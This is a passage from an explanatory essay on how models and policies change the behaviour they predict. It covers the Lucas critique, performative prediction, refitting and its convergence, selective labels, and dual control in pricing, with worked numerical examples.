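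In both cases *k* is still 1, and only the slope has stopped being useful. Haavelmo apparently had this kind of situation in mind in a discussion recorded in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*. He suggested that the past and the future under a new economic regime may share a parameter, rather than the expected value of one variable given another.

In one case that Lucas examined, such errors fade with time. He used a version of the theory by John Muth, in which households estimate their permanent income from their past incomes. If 30% of an unexpected change usually lasts, they raise their estimate each year by 30% of the gap between what they received and what they expected. Ignoring a small correction for discounting, a formula fitted to these households predicts that the permanent €1,000 will raise spending by €300 in the first year, €510 in the second and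 €657 in the third, and eventually by the full amount. A household that believes the announcement will spend the full amount from the start, so the formula's error shrinks each year.

The gap between the old formula and Lucas's doesn't fade if the payment grows. Suppose the payment rises by 3% a year forever, with the same 5% discounting. By Lucas's formulas, households that expect the growth would spend about €2.33 for each euro they currently receive, by borrowing against later payments. The old formula's prediction settles at about €0.94, however long the policy lasts.

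The slope can also change when average incomes do not. If the government starts making unpredictable payments and charges that average to zero, the passing component becomes more variable. In the first example, the permanent and passing variances might be 30 and 70. If the policy raises the passing variance to 120, the slope falls from 0.3 to 30/150, or 0.2.

**Investment and tax credits.** Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much more equipment firms would buy if the government refunded part of the cost through a tax credit. Their method treated every change in the credit as permanent. But governments often want a temporary credit, so that firms bring purchases forward during a recession.

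We can use Lucas's figures of 14% a year for the cost of capital and 15% for depreciation to work out what it costs a firm to use a €100 machine for a year. The cost is the purchase price plus interest, minus what the machine is worth at the end of the year. The table leaves out the tax on profits for simplicity.

| | Price plus interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
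| No credit | €114.00 | €85.00 | €29.00 |
| Permanent 10% credit | €102.60 | €76.50 | €26.10 |
| 10% credit that firms know will end after this year | €102.60 | €85.00 | €17.60 |

A permanent credit also lowers the value of used machines, because new ones stay cheap. When a temporary credit ends, new machines return to full price, so a machine bought during the credit is worth more than it would be under a permanent one. The firm saves €11.40 instead of €2.90, which gives it a much stronger reason to buy now.

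Lucas considered a credit that typically lasts one year and returns after about five years. Introducing it would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. The increase is even larger than the table suggests because firms want less equipment in years without a credit, knowing that the next credit will reduce the value of what they own. For a frequent credit that never lasts, the increase is about seven times the prediction. These calculations assume that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected a more realistic assumption to lower the 4.5 somewhat.

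Lucas also considered the reply that θ changes slowly, so the old models remain good enough for the next few quarters. But some changes are immediate. A tax surcharge announced as temporary cuts take-home pay but hardly affects permanent income, so households immediately start spending a larger share of their take-home pay. Slow changes still cause problems later, and Lucas argued that this had happened with the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

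The models could still forecast well. Forecasters regularly adjusted their equations to match recent errors, which improved their predictions for the next few quarters. But tracking the effects of the current rule in this way tells forecasters little about what a different rule would do. Lucas concluded that governments should change policy through rules that they announce and people understand. Analysts then have some hope of predicting the response, whereas they can't predict how people will react to a series of unexplained decisions.

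### How often the critique matters

The economist Christopher Sims argued that most policy choices stay within a familiar pattern. His argument relies on a distinction that Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez (2008), in *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?*, describe as between a change of policy regime and the evolution of policy within a regime. A central bank that raises interest rates a little when inflation picks up is usually doing what it has done before. In Lucas's notation, λ and θ both stay the same, so a model fitted to past decisions can still predict the effect of this one. This is similar to the first view, except that the decision maker stays close to past decision rules instead of past values.

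If Sims is right, the critique leaves much everyday policy advice untouched. But governments may want advice most when they are considering something new. It can also be unclear when a familiar pattern has ended. One unusually large rise in interest rates may look like an exception, while six in a row would make many people suspect a new rule.

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected all the articles in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper and recorded what evidence each one gave. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also presented a case against it, using the demand for money in the United Kingdom, and reported that many other studies had reached similar results for other economic relations.

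These studies used a test of *super exogeneity*. An analyst fits one equation for a behaviour, such as how much money people hold at a given interest rate, and another for the variable people respond to, here the interest rate. If the second equation changed at some point but the first did not, people apparently responded the same way under the new policy. The critique then doesn't apply to that relation, at least for changes like the one in the data.

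Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used a theoretical model of the economy to check the test and concluded that it can't detect the relevance of the critique in small samples. The household example, where the slope fell from 0.3 to 0.2, shows why. Suppose an analyst has ten years of quarterly data from before the change and ten from after it. Even if nothing but permanent income affects spending and the quarters are independent of each other, the fall of 0.1 is only about as large as its standard error. A test with the usual 5% threshold would detect the change about 18% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the analyst would need about 290 quarters, or more than 70 years, of data on each side of the change.

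Because their test was insensitive, the lack of evidence that Ericsson and Irons found doesn't show that the effect is absent or even small. But the test's insensitivity isn't evidence for the effect either, so it gives the critique little support. It seems most reasonable to work out the size of the effect case by case.

Juselius also points out that whether parameters appear constant in such tests often depends on whether the analyst has accounted for the known reforms and other structural changes during the period. Analysts commonly do this by adding terms to the model for those events. This is legitimate when explaining the past, but nobody can estimate such a term for a reform that has not happened yet.

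### Doubts about structural parameters

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from the preferences of households and the technology of firms, which they expected to stay the same when policy changed. Central banks now use such models, known as dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. But including expectations does not guarantee that a model is stable. Estrella and Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, found evidence that some forward-looking models may be less stable across changes in monetary policy than better-fitting backward-looking models.

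Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez estimated a DSGE model on 184 quarters of US data and let some of its supposedly structural parameters vary over time. One was the probability that a firm reconsiders its price in a given quarter, which many models treat as fixed. If this probability is 25%, a firm goes four quarters between reviews on average. The estimated time between reviews fell quickly in the 1960s and began to rise only in the late 1970s. It was generally shorter when inflation was rising and longer when inflation was falling.

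This makes sense, since a fixed price gets out of date faster when inflation is high. But it means that the probability results from firms' decisions and depends on policy in the way Lucas described. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez took the drift as a sign of a misspecified model and suggested models in which firms choose when to change their prices. They did not recommend abandoning DSGE models, and they acknowledged that their sample was short and their estimates imprecise.

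Cogley (2008), in *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, questioned this reading of the results. The researchers had let only one parameter vary at a time, because estimating several together was too difficult for the methods available. Whenever a pricing parameter could vary, the central bank's rule had to stay fixed. If the rule had changed instead, the estimate of the pricing parameter might have shifted to make up for it.

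Cogley had worked with Argia Sbordone on a model in which the long-run trend of inflation could vary while the pricing parameters stayed constant. Its inflation predictions had a correlation of 0.979 with those of a statistical model that did not impose their pricing theory. Letting the pricing parameters vary as well brought no convincing improvement. The match is too close to dismiss, but the two studies differed in several other ways, and Cogley himself described the question as open.

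Estimates of preferences and technology can change even if preferences and technology do not. Cogley explains that fitting a misspecified model finds the parameter values that come closest to matching the data, and these values may be different under a different policy. For example, if the bakery's demand is the curve 60 − 2*p* − 0.5(*p* − 10)², a straight line fitted to sales at €9, €10 and €11 has a slope of −2, while one fitted at €11, €12 and €13 has a slope of −4. Customers have not changed, but an analyst who believes demand is linear would think they had become twice as sensitive to price.

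Whether a relation is structural also depends on the decision. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez quote the economist Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 remark that structure "is relative to the domain of modifications anticipated". Their example is technology, which most DSGE models treat as given. Firms develop new technology for a purpose, so a lasting change in the relative cost of labour and machinery may lead them to invent different production methods. An analyst could reasonably ignore this when predicting the effect of a small change in interest rates next year, but probably not when considering a large and permanent tax on labour.

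Another objection, which Grossman discusses in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, comes from Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon. They argue that the critique also applies to the method of policy evaluation recommended by Lucas and Thomas Sargent. The method compares rules as if people expected each one to last. But if governments use the results to choose new rules, people have reason to expect further changes and will act accordingly. Grossman proposed also modelling how governments choose their policies. This could improve forecasts, but if the model already explains what the government will do, it is less clear what advice an analyst can give.

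### What evidence could show in advance

Several kinds of evidence can make it more likely that a relation will survive a decision, though none can prove it.

An earlier change of policy can help test whether a relation stays the same when policy changes. Cogley imagines a very long data set with one unexpected change of policy in the middle. If the model is correct, the estimates for the policy rule will differ between the two halves, but those for preferences and technology will be the same. Real data are rarely this good, and the household example shows how much data may be needed. The earlier change should also resemble the planned one. For example, if spending habits stayed the same through several temporary tax cuts, that is weak evidence that they would stay the same after a permanent cut.

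**Differences between groups.** Comparing people who already live under different conditions can show how behaviour depends on those conditions. Suppose permanent differences account for 80% of the variance in income among salaried workers and 30% among farmers. If *k* is 1 for both groups, Friedman's theory predicts a slope of 0.8 for the workers and 0.3 for the farmers. Finding both slopes would support the theory and give some grounds for predicting the slope in a third group. Lucas considered such comparisons the most striking confirmation of Friedman's theory. They are useful here because they test how θ varies with conditions and don't require it to stay constant. But the groups may also differ in other ways, such as how easily they can borrow.

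Some parts of a model can be measured separately, just as an engineer can measure a tyre's friction without driving the car. For example, Cogley and Sbordone's model implied that the median price lasted 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that another study found by looking at individual prices. This agreement makes it less likely that the model's figure is just whatever value made it fit the data. But it doesn't show that prices would last equally long if inflation rose sharply.

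A trial of the new rule gives the most direct evidence, but people may respond differently because they know it is a trial. Households that receive an extra €1,000 a year for two years have no reason to spend as if it would last forever. The trial would measure the effect of a temporary payment, even if the government planned to make it permanent later.

Some decisions are so new that most of this evidence is missing. Lucas thought that accurately assessing the US investment tax credit of 1962 would require knowing what rule firms believed the government was following. He considered this difficult, and perhaps impossible, to work out because the policy was so new at the time.

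## Third view: keep refitting on new data

The first two views both require knowledge that can be hard to get. Staying close to the data requires judging how far to trust the model, and relying on structural relations requires knowing how people will respond to a new decision rule. Refitting seems to require neither. The decision maker uses the model, records what happens, fits the model again and repeats. If people have changed their behaviour because of the model, the next model is fitted to records of the changed behaviour, even if nobody understands why it changed.

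Many organisations that use predictive models already refit them on new data. The best argument for doing so is the mathematical result that, under some conditions, repeated refitting leads to a model whose predictions stay accurate when people react to them.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani asked when a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) sets out their model of the market for a typical commodity. Suppliers' expectations depend on the published forecast *P*, and the resulting price is *R*(*P*). The forecast comes true if *R*(*P*) = *P*.

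Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast of the price of potatoes and farmers plant more when the forecast is higher. The resulting price, in euros per tonne, is

*R*(*P*) = 300 − 0.5*P*

A forecast of €240 leads to so much planting that the price is only €180, and a forecast of €180 leads to a price of €210. But if the ministry publishes €200, the price is €200, because that forecast allows for the farmers' reaction to it.

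Such a forecast always exists if prices stay within fixed limits and *R* is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the price jump. The curve of outcomes must then meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Herbert Simon applied the same reasoning to election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader or the underdog.

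When the outcome does jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a school gives extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below 80%. A group of similar pupils would have a 90% chance of graduating with the help and a 70% chance without it. Any prediction below 80% gets them the help and turns out too low, while any prediction of 80% or more turns out too high.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* argues that Simon's use of the mathematics is misplaced, because the real burden of the proof is sociological. Palacio-Vera adds that to calculate the correct forecast, forecasters need to know *R*, including how far people will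 believe them.

Refitting can avoid this last problem because it can find the correct forecast by trial, without the ministry knowing anything about *R*. Suppose the ministry publishes last year's price as its forecast each year. If it starts with a forecast of €240, the yearly prices are €180, €210, €195 and €202.50, and they keep getting closer to €200.

But this works only if farmers respond weakly enough. Suppose instead that *R*(*P*) = 500 − 1.5*P*, with a minimum price of zero. The correct forecast is again €200, but refitting moves away from it. A first forecast of €210 leads to prices of €185, €222.50 and €166.25, and the swings grow until the price alternates between zero and €500.

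People may also revise their own expectations after mistakes. Palacio-Vera models two types of people who do this. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If enough people are hermits, the group settles by itself, and a forecaster can make a correct public forecast without knowing how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and believes a public forecast, it can come true even when nobody could have made a correct private one.

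The bank run shows that a forecast can come true without being a good one. Suppose each depositor withdraws with the probability a newspaper publishes. A forecast of 50% then comes true, but it gives no information about which depositors will withdraw. A forecast of 0% would also come true, and it would be right about every depositor and prevent the run.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the prediction makes outcomes jump, provided that they may randomise. The school, for example, could randomly give half of the pupils a prediction of 79.9% and the other half 80%. On average, 80% of them would graduate, almost exactly as predicted. But Perdomo also proves that predictions can pass every such test of accuracy and still explain none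 of the variation in outcomes.

### Stable and optimal models

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues apply these ideas to models that make a separate prediction for each person. They write *D*(θ) for the distribution of people's characteristics and outcomes that results from using the model with parameters θ. They assume that a given model always produces the same distribution, whatever models were used before it.

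The *loss* measures how bad a prediction is, for example by its squared error. Let Risk(θ, *D*) be the average loss of model θ on data from *D*. Refitting replaces the current model θ with the model θ′ that has the lowest Risk(θ′, *D*(θ)). The two terms that describe where this might lead now have exact definitions:

- A model θₛ is stable if no other model has a lower risk on *D*(θₛ), the data that θₛ itself produces.
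- A model θₒ is optimal if Risk(θₒ, *D*(θₒ)) is as low as possible, when we judge every model on the data that its own use produces.

An example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows how they differ. A bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it charged everyone the same interest rate, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. But the bank charges less to borrowers with a higher predicted chance of repayment, which helps them repay. Each percentage point that the prediction is above or below 50% moves the actual chance of repayment by 0.3 points in the same direction.

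The first model, fitted to data from before the bank varied its rates, predicts that 60% and 40% will repay. When the bank uses it, 63% and 37% repay. Refitting changes the predictions to 63% and 37%. A second refit changes them to 63.9% and 36.1%, and with further refits they settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%.

| | Predicted repayment (A / B) | Actual repayment (A / B) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
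| First model | 60% / 40% | 63% / 37% | 0.2340 |
| Stable model | 64.3% / 35.7% | 64.3% / 35.7% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal model | 75% / 25% | 67.5% / 32.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the groups, but it has the lowest error because it also makes the borrowers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to *learning*, which means predicting well under current conditions. Refitting only minimizes error on the current data, so it doesn't account for any gain from changing the data.

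In this case, that may be a good thing, because only 32.5% of group B repay under the optimal model, fewer than under the stable model. The bank's lower prediction error does not help them. The model is optimal only for the loss the analyst chose, and a different model would be optimal if that loss also counted the cost of defaults.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) gives a similar argument for refitting. When several forecasts would each come true if made, which one refitting reaches depends on accidents such as the starting point. An AI system that refits could be safer than one that picks the forecast with the best score, because its predictions are honest and it doesn't choose among outcomes to serve any goal.

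If the loss does measure what the decision maker cares about, a stable model is a weaker achievement than an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when changing the model shifts the data only slightly and the loss is strongly curved. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stressed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that they can also be far apart, and developed methods that search for the optimal model directly under additional assumptions.

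Checking that a model is stable is also much easier than checking that it is optimal. The bank only has to refit on its current data and see whether the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains that checking optimality means comparing the model with every other model, each on the data that it would itself produce. The data for another model don't exist until somebody uses that model or works out what would happen if they did.

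### When refitting settles

Perdomo and colleagues give a condition under which refitting is certain to reach a stable model. It depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* ε limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the average distance that records would have to move to turn one into the other.
- The curvature γ describes how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best model. The higher it is, the more firmly the data determine which model is best.
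- The smoothness β limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss, and so how strongly it pulls on the model.

Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks with every refit and there is only one stable model. For a model that predicts a single average by least squares, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be less than 1. In the potato examples, ε is 0.5 in the market that settles and 1.5 in the one that doesn't. The commuter's routine also settled only when each extra minute allowed added less than a minute to the average.

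Refitting may not converge if any of these requirements fails. Suppose the loss is linear in the model's parameter, so it has no curvature. The best model is then always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. Perdomo and colleagues show that refitting can alternate between the ends forever, however weakly the data depend on the model. Refitting also cycles in the school example, because outcomes jump at the 80% threshold. A prediction of 70% leads to a 90% graduation rate, and a prediction of 90% leads back to 70%.

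This is a serious limitation because decision makers often use thresholds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) notes that the standard condition therefore excludes important uses in medicine and education. It also reports that finding a single stable model can be computationally very hard when the data respond strongly to the model, even if they respond smoothly.

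One solution is to use a random mixture of models. An *online* learning algorithm updates its model as new data arrive. Its *regret* is the total loss of the models it used minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. Some algorithms guarantee that average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data, so the guarantee also covers people who react to the model.

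Farina and Perdomo prove that if a decision maker runs such an algorithm and then chooses at random among all the models it has produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret, meaning that no single model would have a loss lower by more than that amount on the data the mixture produces. The proof requires no assumption about how people respond. Ordinary refitting qualifies if the loss is sufficiently curved and the analyst refits on the whole history instead of only the latest data. The shortfall from exact stability then shrinks roughly in proportion to log(*T*)/*T* after *T* rounds. In the original results of Perdomo and colleagues for limited data, the number of records required could grow exponentially with the number of variables.

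In the school example, predictions can become stable in this way without becoming accurate. Suppose the school always predicts the average graduation rate over all previous years, starting with one year in which 70% graduated without help. It predicts 70%, gives the help, and sees 90% graduate. The average is now 80%, so it gives no help and 70% graduate. The next prediction is 76.7%, so it gives the help again and 90% graduate. The predictions approach 80%, but the school helps only every other year group, so the graduation rate keeps alternating between 70% and 90%.

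In the long run, no fixed prediction would have had a lower average squared error on these records. Yet every prediction is wrong by about 10 points, and half of the year groups don't get help that would have raised their graduation rate by 20 points. Keeping the old data has stopped the predictions from swinging between 70% and 90%, but it hasn't given the school a good rule for deciding who gets help.

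### Strong feedback and stable signals

An analyst can also get refitting to converge by making the model respond less strongly to new data. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (Zhong, Liu and Liu, 2025) does this with a method that balances prediction errors against a penalty on large parameters. The condition for convergence is ε*C* < 1, where ε is a version of sensitivity based on prediction errors and *C* is a user-set weight on errors. Lowering *C* therefore allows the condition to hold when the data respond more strongly to the model.

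Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses a penalty to show what refitting can learn even when a model's influence is very large. The example is a video platform that predicts how long visitors will watch each video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so people watch them for longer. Let *f**(*x*) be the quality of video *x*, which doesn't depend on the model and which Hardt calls the *stable signal*. If the current prediction is *f*(*x*), the average watch time is

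α*f**(*x*) + β*f*(*x*)

Here α is the strength of the stable signal and β is the strength of the model's influence, a different quantity from the smoothness β above.

The platform refits by minimising squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. If the average watch time of a video is *m*, the best new prediction *a* minimises (*a* − *m*)² + δ*a*². Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(*a* − *m*) + 2δ*a* = 0, so *a* = *m*/(1 + δ). Substituting the formula for average watch time gives the new model:

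*f*′ = (α*f** + β*f*)/(1 + δ)

The predictions stop changing when *f*′ equals *f*, at α*f**/(1 + δ − β). Each refit multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ), so refitting converges from any starting point if |β| is below 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes refitting converge however strong the influence is.

Suppose α = 1, β = 2 and δ = 3. Each new prediction is then (*f** + 2*f*)/4. Video A's quality is 4 minutes and video B's is 8, but the first model wrongly predicts 12 minutes for A and 2 for B.

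| | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Watch time of A | Watch time of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 12 | 2 | 28 | 12 |
| First refit | 7 | 3 | 18 | 14 |
| Second refit | 4.5 | 3.5 | 13 | 15 |
| Third refit | 3.25 | 3.75 | 10.5 | 15.5 |
| Where it settles | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

The third refit puts the videos in the right order, although the model's influence is twice as strong as quality's. Without the penalty, the prediction for A would have grown from 12 to 28 to 60 and kept growing without limit.

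But the predictions settle at 0.5*f** while watch times average 2*f**, so they are too low by a factor of four, because the penalty makes every new prediction a quarter of the latest watch time. Multiplying the final predictions by four before using them would not correct this. The platform would then predict 2*f**, which would raise watch times to 5*f**, and the predictions would still be too low. The result is useful for choosing which video to recommend, but not for decisions that depend on the actual number of minutes, such as how much server capacity to buy.

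The platform can learn more by looking at how the predictions change from one refit to the next. The prediction for A falls by 5 minutes and then by 2.5, a ratio of one half. Hardt shows that this ratio equals β/(1 + δ), so β must be 2. The platform can then work out that quality accounts for 28 − 2 × 12 = 4 minutes of A's watch time. This takes only two refits, but β and the quality of the videos must stay the same in the meantime.

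If only the order matters, the platform can rescale the predictions to the same overall size before each use instead of applying a penalty. This recovers the right order for any positive β, unless the first model is the exact opposite of the stable signal. Hardt mentions a platform where clicks depend 90% on display ranking and 10% on quality. There, the proof's measure of the remaining distortion shrinks by at least a tenth with each refit, so about seven refits are enough to halve it.

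Even the order can be wrong if the model influences some videos more than others. Suppose β is 3 for video A, perhaps because of its eye-catching thumbnail, and zero for video B, while δ is still 3. A's prediction settles at 4/(4 − 3) = 4 minutes and B's at 8/4 = 2, so the worse video ranks first. Refitting still settles, but we can no longer tell from a consistent ranking which video is better.

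Hardt's result also requires the distributions under all the models to have the same *support*, meaning that any kind of case that can occur under one model can occur under all the others. A model may make a kind of case rare but must not eliminate it. With unlimited data, even a rare kind of case provides enough records to refit the model's prediction for it.

A decision can easily break this condition. Suppose the platform shows only the video with the highest prediction, and a video that nobody sees keeps its old prediction. In the example above, the prediction for B stays at 2 minutes, while the prediction for A falls from 12 to 7, 4.5 and 3.25, approaching 2 but never dropping below it. The platform therefore shows the worse video forever, and refitting never corrects the mistake because there are no new data about B.

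The same problem limits refitting outside the fitted range. If a decision leads to cases nobody has seen before, the first model has to extrapolate, and refitting can help only after the outcomes have been observed. If the decision prevents some cases from occurring, there are no outcomes to observe for them.

Hardt's main result also assumes that the model can fit each kind of case separately. A more restrictive model, such as a straight line, trades accuracy on some kinds of case against accuracy on others, so a change in how often each kind occurs can change its predictions for all of them. If the model is misspecified, refitting can make decisions worse, as happens in a well-known model of airline seat sales.

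**Training on generated text.** Language models face a related problem when they train on text that earlier models wrote. Hardt considers a model that predicts the next word and trains in each round on a mixture of real text and its own latest output. If 10% of the mixture is real, each round removes 10% of the remaining error, so less than a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds. The real share can shrink over time, but if it shrinks too fast, some error is permanent. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove all the error, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it. Progress is much slower if developers keep all the old generated text in the training data. If 10% of the text added each round is real, halving the error again takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results assume unlimited data in which every relevant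 context stays represented. They therefore leave out the known danger that rare expressions drop out of a limited sample and later models never learn them. With no real text, Hardt's theory predicts no change in the model, although earlier research found that such training can make models degenerate. The calculations are a better guide to how real text corrects existing errors than to how quickly new ones build up.

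### Refitting on accepted cases only

When a bank observes repayment only from the applicants it accepts, refitting can fail even if nobody reacts to the model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a simple example. All applicants would repay. 10% are type A and 90% are type B. The bank's model has a single parameter θ, which can't be negative. It gives type A a score of θ and type B a score of −θ, and turns the scores into predicted chances of repayment. The bank accepts anyone with a score of at least zero.

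If the bank could observe whether each applicant would repay, the best model would have θ = 0, because any higher θ would improve the predictions for type A but worsen those for the much larger type B. This is a poor model, since it predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, but it leads the bank to accept all applicants.

Now suppose the bank starts with θ slightly above zero. It accepts only type A applicants, and all of them repay. Refitting on these records raises θ to the highest permitted value, and further refits leave it there. If that value is 3, the model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for type A and a 5% chance for type B. The model fits the bank's records almost perfectly, but the bank turns away 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid. Because the analyst could set the maximum as high as they like, the refitted model can be arbitrarily far from the one that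 full data would give.

A more flexible model could give separate predictions for the two types, but it would still be fitted without any data on type B. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore propose refitting on all applicants and making a pessimistic assumption about those the bank rejected. The analyst sets a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repayment and penalises the model according to the worst case in that range. This combines refitting with the caution of the first view.

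The analyst can get the range from similar applicants whom the bank accepted, now or in the past. Suppose the analyst knows that the chance of repayment changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants. If accepted applicants who differ from a rejected applicant by one unit repay 60% of the time, the rejected applicant's chance of repaying is between 45% and 75%. The range is wider for applicants who differ more from everyone the bank has accepted.

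The researchers tested this in a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds of refitting. They based the starting credit scores on real data. The scores then rose for applicants who were more likely than not to repay and fell for those who were less likely, with larger changes when the model predicted a higher chance of repayment. Of the methods they compared, the pessimistic one stayed closest to the stable model that the bank would have reached with full information. A method that reused data from earlier rounds without allowing for rejected applicants performed almost the same as refitting on accepted applicants only. This suggests that keeping old records is not enough if they leave out the same people.

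In the main tests, Valdrighi and colleagues treated the limit of 15 points as known. A real bank that always follows a strict threshold can't learn this limit from its accepted applicants, because the chance of repayment might change more sharply among those it rejects. The bank would need some outcomes from applicants below the threshold. In an additional experiment, the researchers estimated the limit from a small group of applicants whom the simulated bank accepted at random.

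## Fourth view: vary your decisions in order to learn

The fourth view is that a decision maker should sometimes choose an action other than the one that looks best, because seeing the outcome will improve later decisions. The simulated bank did this when it accepted a few applicants at random. A shop might do it by trying another price.

### A price that never looks wrong

Suppose the bakery's true demand is the line from the first view, *q* = 60 − 2*p*, so the best price is €15, which would bring in €450 a day. But the owner believes that demand is *q* = 80 − 4*p*, which would make €10 the best price. The owner therefore charges €10 and expects to sell 40 cakes. True demand at €10 is also 40, so sales match the owner's expectation. The bakery takes in €400 a day, €50 less than it could, and the owner can't discover this by collecting more data at €10.

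This is a self-confirming equilibrium, but the model is not misspecified. Demand really is a straight line, and the owner merely has the wrong numbers in it. The same thing can happen at other prices. An owner who believes *q* = *a* − *bp* charges *a*/(2*b*) and expects to sell *a*/2, and for each price there is one belief that the resulting sales confirm:

| Owner's belief | Price charged | Expected and actual sales | Daily revenue |
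|---|---|---|---|
| 80 − 4*p* | €10 | 40 | €400 |
| 72 − 3*p* | €12 | 36 | €432 |
| 60 − 2*p* (true) | €15 | 30 | €450 |
| 40 − *p* | €20 | 20 | €400 |

Charging €12 for a few days would expose the mistake in the first row, because the owner would expect 32 sales a day and see about 36. Before the test, though, the owner would expect it to lower daily revenue from €400 to €384, when it would actually raise revenue to about €432.

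Firms often set prices the way this owner does. *Optimizing Revenue Maximization and Demand Learning in Airline Revenue Management* (2022) describes it as common industry practice to estimate demand and then choose prices as if the latest estimates were the true values.

### Dual control

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum developed *dual control*, a theory of such problems, in 1960. According to WordDisk's *Dual control theory*, a controller aims both to run the system as well as current knowledge allows and to experiment so that it can run the system better later. These two aims may conflict.

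Suppose a more open-minded owner knows that demand is either 60 − 2*p* or 90 − 4.5*p*. The best price is €15 in the first case and €10 in the second, and the best revenue is €450 in both. The two lines cross at €12, where both give sales of 36. If the owner gives the first line a 60% chance and maximises today's expected revenue, she charges exactly €12. She can't tell from sales at that price which line is true, so the 60% never changes and the bakery takes €432 a day forever.

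A day at €15 would bring in €450 or about €338, depending on which line is true. Weighted by the owner's beliefs, the average is €405, which is €27 less than at €12. But the bakery would sell about 30 cakes on one line and 22 or 23 on the other, so if daily sales have a standard deviation of 2 cakes, one day is almost enough to tell which line is true. The owner can then earn €18 a day more than before and recover the €27 within two days. A test at €10 would lose only €12 on average, but it would distinguish the lines less clearly because the expected sales, 40 and 45 cakes, are closer together.

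Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can, in principle, find the best balance. The owner starts with the last day, when learning has no further use, and works out the best price for every belief they might hold by then. For the day before, they judge each price by its expected revenue plus the value of the beliefs its sales might lead to. They repeat this step for each earlier day until they reach today. The calculation is manageable with two candidate lines, but with several unknown numbers there are far too many possible beliefs, so engineers usually use approximations.

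*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) studied a seller who is choosing between two demand models and always charges the price that looks best today. According to *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014), the earlier paper showed that when only one price fails to distinguish the models, the seller has some chance of settling on that price and some chance of reaching the true best price.

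The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that a decision maker who values future gains less than present ones may follow an optimal plan and still never find the best action. For example, an owner who is closing the bakery tomorrow has no reason to run the test.

### Refitting rules that settle on a wrong value

The owners above started with fixed beliefs, but somebody who refits after every observation can also get stuck. In the 1970s, simulations suggested that refitting worked for steering an output to a known target, for example when choosing drug doses to keep patients' responses at a certain level. Lai and Robbins (1982), in *Iterated least squares in multiperiod control*, proved that it can fail. After each result, their rule fits a straight line by least squares and picks the input that would hit the target if the line were true. In some cases, the input may, by chance, end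 up at one end of its permitted range and stay there.

*Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing* (den Boer and Zwart, 2014) extended the proof to pricing. Suppose the bakery may charge at most €16. It tries €9 and €11 for a day each and, by bad luck, sells 39 and 36 cakes instead of the expected 42 and 38. The fitted line is 52.5 − 1.5*p*, which makes €17.50 look best, so the bakery charges €16. Its sales there average 28. Refitting moves the slope only to about −1.6, because the slope still depends on the two unlucky days, and the price that looks best is still above €16. More days at €16 give a very precise estimate of sales at that price but never correct the slope.

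The bakery loses only €2 a day in this example. Den Boer and Zwart also acknowledge that a manager whose price was stuck at the limit would raise the limit. But their simulations suggest that prices can settle on a wrong value inside the permitted range too, where nothing would alert the manager.

They also explain why a wrong line does more harm in pricing than in Lai and Robbins's problem. If the bakery wanted to sell exactly 40 cakes a day, an owner who believed sales followed 80 − 4*p* would charge €10 and sell 40. A line that matches the results at the chosen input is enough to hit a known target, but maximising revenue also requires the right slope.

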